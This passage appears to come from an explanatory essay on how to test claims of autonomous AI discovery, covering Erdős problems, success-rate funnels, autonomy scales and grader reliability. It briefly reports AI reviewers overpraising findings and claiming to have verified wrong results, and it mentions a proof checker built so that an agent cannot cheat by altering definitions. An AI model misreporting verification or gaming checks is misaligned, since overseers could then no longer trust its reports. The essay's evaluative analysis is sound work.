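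Outsiders often can't run checks like these, because the checks require the records of the run as well as the code. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 research systems had public code, but only 38% had public execution records or random seeds, which are needed to reproduce a run.

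## How can a claim of autonomous discovery be tested?

In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems in mathematics, but all ten already had published solutions. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a famous conjecture from the same collection of problems, and that result was new. The mathematics was sound in both cases, so a proof checker could not have shown which result was new. To test a claim of autonomous discovery, outsiders also need to know how many attempts failed, what people contributed and who graded the work.

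### Was the answer already published?

Both announcements concerned problems from Thomas Bloom's website, which collects Paul Erdős's questions. At the end of October 2025 it listed 685 of its 1,105 problems as open, according to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). "Open" there roughly means only that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one.

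Scientific American reports that the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of these problems and got a reference to a solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, then found solutions to nine more the same way. Sellke's post accurately described the ten as "listed as open". OpenAI's Kevin Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", which Bloom called "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

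A model can also work out an answer for itself that someone has already published. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, Aletheia, found a simple counterexample that settled problem 397. GPT-5.2 Pro and another AI system later found the same one. People then noticed that the problem was nearly identical to one on a 2012 exam for choosing China's mathematical olympiad team, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026).

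Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning logs and found no sign that it had taken its answer directly from a published one. Aletheia could still have absorbed the idea in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests training a model only on mathematics written before a certain date and comparing its discoveries with what people found afterwards, which would largely remove this doubt.

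Claims of novelty tend to shrink as people keep searching the literature. Feng and colleagues at one point credited Aletheia with nine new solutions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives a later count of five, and the current count is four. Every reduction came from the search for earlier solutions, not from mathematical errors. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only 38% had a described method for checking novelty.

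A forgotten solution is much less likely when many specialists have worked on a problem, as they had on the conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI published a disproof in May 2026 with supporting remarks from mathematicians including Bloom, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

GPT-6 Astra has since settled problem 1 on Bloom's list, which Erdős posed in 1931 at the age of 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8, have this property, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. The model disproved this by showing that, for large enough *n*, the largest number can be as small a share of 2^*n*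 as one likes.

An answer can be new even if none of the ideas behind it are. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that a small change to an existing method may solve even a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

### How many attempts failed?

Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because companies rarely disclose the problems their systems failed to solve. The Aletheia study is a useful exception. Between December 2 and 9, 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open on Bloom's site. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, another checks it and a third revises it, until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Mathematicians then graded the approved solutions.

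| Stage | Answers remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Approved by Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Clear enough for people to grade | 200 |
| Technically correct | 63 |
| Correct for the question Erdős meant | 13 |
| Apparently new | 4 |

The success rate is 31.5% of graded answers, 6.5% of graded answers or 0.6% of all problems, depending on the row. All three figures are accurate, but only the last is a success rate for new results. It may be slightly too low, because nobody graded the 488 answers that the checker didn't approve.

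The four new results were also modest. Two solved only part of a problem, and Feng and colleagues judged that none of the four deserved a research paper by itself. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were difficult.

Nine months later, Adamczewski and Bloom ran a harder test, using the 68 conjectures that Bloom had selected for the FrontierMath Erdős benchmark. Each would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person settled it. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, without human guidance and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, or 3%. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 settled none. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out too late for the test.

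A success rate means little without a description of the problems. The 3% is more impressive than it looks because these problems were far harder than the ones Aletheia had solved. The rate behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts was higher, at roughly 9%, but it included partial results, and OpenAI had chosen the list of problems.

Adamczewski and Bloom also gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets. This raised the total to five conjectures.

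| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Ten of the 14 successes came from two problems. If all the problems had been equally hard for the model, 14 successes in roughly 200 attempts would have covered about a dozen problems instead of five. More spending solved more problems, but the cost per solved problem rose from about $10,000 in the first run to more than $44,000 across all the attempts.

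### How much did people contribute?

Several researchers have proposed scales of autonomy, modelled partly on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) rate a mathematical result separately for autonomy and importance. The autonomy rating is H if humans did most of the core mathematics, C if people and AI both made essential contributions, and A if the AI produced the core without essential human help. A result can get an A even if people posed the question, corrected small errors and wrote the final paper.

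| Importance | Standard | Example from Google's own work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A contest problem or student exercise | Erdős problem 652 (A) |
| 1 | New, but too minor for a research paper | Erdős problem 1051 (A) |
| 2 | Publishable in a reputable journal | Formula for eigenweights (A) |
| 3 | Good enough for one of the top five journals | None |
| 4 | A landmark for a generation | None |

Eigenweights are constants in a formula that connects geometry with number theory. Three mathematicians had calculated some of them but didn't know how to find them all. Aletheia found a general method without human help, using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the three. This is a good example of autonomous innovation, but it came from a wider set of trials that produced no autonomous progress on most problems.

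Results from later in 2026 belong in the bottom row. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be C4, since both made essential contributions. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is harder to rate, because staff moved agents between problems and passed ideas between groups. It would be a C if that help was "essential" and an A if it wasn't, but the scale has no rule for deciding this.

The scale can also understate an AI's influence, because it treats inspiration from an AI differently from inspiration from a person. Feng and colleagues rate a result H if a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea but the AI makes no mathematical contribution of its own. If a person's remark led an AI to the key idea, the remark would presumably count as essential human help and rule out an A.

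Other scales measure different things. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), "AI as Research Associate", a researcher brings an idea and a plan, the agent runs the experiments, and the researcher reviews and steers the work. Feng and colleagues would give most projects of this kind a C. Guo and colleagues' framework, published in *The Innovation Reviews* on December 4, links levels of autonomy to stages of research. This makes sense because an agent may run experiments alone but still need a person to frame the question, and a single grade would hide that difference.

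Ratings also depend on who assigns them. When Ding and colleagues had a second person classify research systems, the two raters agreed less often about autonomy than about which files the developers had released. Labels can also overstate what a system does. Ding and colleagues classified nine systems as running a closed loop, in which results feed into the next step, but seven of them only reran experiments mechanically.

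A record of what people did is therefore more useful than a grade. Feng and colleagues propose "human-AI interaction cards" for this purpose, and they published their prompts and Aletheia's outputs. Repeating a run is another good test, because a success that depended on a person's hint or a lucky choice should be hard to reproduce without it. GPT-6 Astra settled problem 74 in all six attempts, using what Adamczewski and Bloom think are three distinct arguments, so luck is a poor explanation.

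### How reliable are the graders?

Aletheia's checker was much more reliable on easier problems. On 30 advanced olympiad-style problems, the agent returned 29 solutions, and human experts judged 98.3% of them correct. On exercises for doctoral students, it answered fewer than 60% and got more than 82% of those right. On the Erdős problems, only 31.5% of the answers that the checker approved and people could grade were correct.

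Part of the drop may be due to the weaker model that Feng and colleagues used for the Erdős problems. But a drop is expected with any imperfect verifier as correct answers become rarer. The checker was still useful as a filter, because the mathematicians didn't have to review 488 of the 700 answers, but it would have been unreliable as the final check.

The AI Scientist's reviewer accepted about half of a conference's rejected papers, and AI reviewers can be too generous in other fields as well. *The AI Research Assistant* (2026), a case study of mathematical research, found that AI systems tended to overpraise findings and sometimes claimed to have verified results that were wrong. They also couldn't judge whether a result was interesting or worth publishing. Those systems are now most of a year old, and newer ones may be better critics.

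Human experts also disagree about whether to accept a proof. Five mathematicians graded Aletheia's original solution to problem 1051, and four accepted it. The fifth objected that a step the model called "standard" needed a proof, and the five still disagreed after discussing it. First Proof, which tests AI on problems whose solutions mathematicians have kept unpublished, handles such disagreement by using several referees. In its second round, 30 experts reviewed 39 solutions without knowing who had written them, and each solution had two or three referees. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade.

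Formal proof avoids such disputes about correctness. Adamczewski and Bloom used a checker that requires the statement to match a trusted copy exactly and then rechecks the whole proof in isolation, so an agent can't cheat by altering a definition. But somebody still has to check that the trusted statement expresses the intended problem. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 were to questions that Erdős hadn't meant to ask, often trivial ones. In another case, Erdős's own paper had misstated the problem.

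### Do agents already discover on their own?

Anthropic has made some of the boldest claims. Zubair Jandali, who leads its commercial life sciences work, told R&D World that "Claude can run the work" of research, not just help with it. He argues that the scientific method is a loop, like the one agents already follow when writing software. In September, Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made its first "discovery" in molecular biology, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026).

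Jandali's comparison leaves out how much longer each turn of the loop takes in biology.

Mathematics provides a better argument for this position. GPT-6 Astra worked on Bloom's 68 conjectures with no human guidance, a fixed budget and a strict proof checker. It settled two that had no known solution, and each was worth a good paper. Adamczewski and Bloom also reported the failures. The two results are new, correct and useful, and nobody made any decisions between assigning the conjectures and receiving the results.

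Human mathematicians depend on colleagues, libraries and software, and we still credit them with theorems. Some critics object that it is misleading to present an AI system as the discoverer, because new knowledge comes from collaboration and an expanding set of tools. This is a good reason to share the credit, but it doesn't show that the system discovered nothing.

The more important limit is that Bloom chose the problems. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Agents have made discoveries on assigned problems in mathematics, but the evidence is weaker that they can find the problems themselves or make discoveries on assigned problems in biology.

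### Does discovery depend on cheap checking?

Zitnik argues that methods which generate and score many candidates have worked best where checking each one takes almost no effort. Ding and colleagues make the related argument that a discovery is credible when it is accepted on the basis of a verifier's check rather than the model's own judgment.

The evidence mostly supports them, but quick, easy checking isn't strictly necessary. Aletheia found the eigenweights formula without a formal proof checker, and GPT-5 improved a method of joining DNA even though testing it took scientists at least a day. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology and materials science. Experiments in those fields can be expensive, but a model can learn from the many that people have already done.

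Easy checking doesn't guarantee that a model will solve a problem either. An automatic checker was available for all 68 of Bloom's conjectures, but GPT-6 Astra left 63 unsettled. An automatic checker also speeds up only part of the checking. In the Aletheia study, the slowest step was finding out whether a solution was already in the literature and whether it answered the intended question.

If generating ideas is getting easier faster than testing them is, untested ideas should pile up. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes validation as a new bottleneck in science, and Stanford HAI finds that testing ideas by experiment remains expensive and slow.

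Laboratory records would be better evidence that the bottleneck has moved than a growing list of untested ideas, because they could show whether the time between proposing a hypothesis and testing it has increased. The list alone wouldn't be enough, since it can grow even when a scientist tests twice as many ideas as before.

Generating ideas or writing code faster saves little time when testing takes up most of a project. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the startup Capable as an example of a faster laboratory. Capable says it can go from an AI drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its system designs drugs with AI. The others include fast chemical synthesis and tests on cells and mice, which means much of the speed came from building a better laboratory.

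### Does good science need people?

In May 2026, *Nature* published an editorial, *Why AI cannot do good science without humans*, alongside the papers on Co-Scientist and Robin. Nature Asia reported that the developers of both systems agreed that a scientist would always be in the loop. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) asks whether we need autonomous AI systems at all, since they may do more harm than slower research led by people.

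One argument for this position comes from Feng and colleagues, who believe that people should always write mathematics papers, even when AI supplied all the mathematics, because an author has to answer for the proofs and for crediting earlier work. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but it doesn't show that a system can't make the discovery, since the head of a laboratory can also take responsibility for a result that somebody else found.

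Adamczewski and Bloom expect the effect of AI proofs on mathematics to depend on whether human experts understand the ideas in them. The example of an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports this, although people may need to do less work to understand proofs as models get better at explaining them.

The most persuasive argument is that somebody has to decide what is worth knowing. Guo and colleagues expect people to remain central to that decision. Fujimura's five papers showed that current agents are weak at it, but this doesn't establish a permanent limit. Researchers could test this ability directly by having agents and scientists each propose questions in the same field. They could then pursue a random selection from both lists, without knowing who had proposed which, and check several years later which answers other scientists had used.
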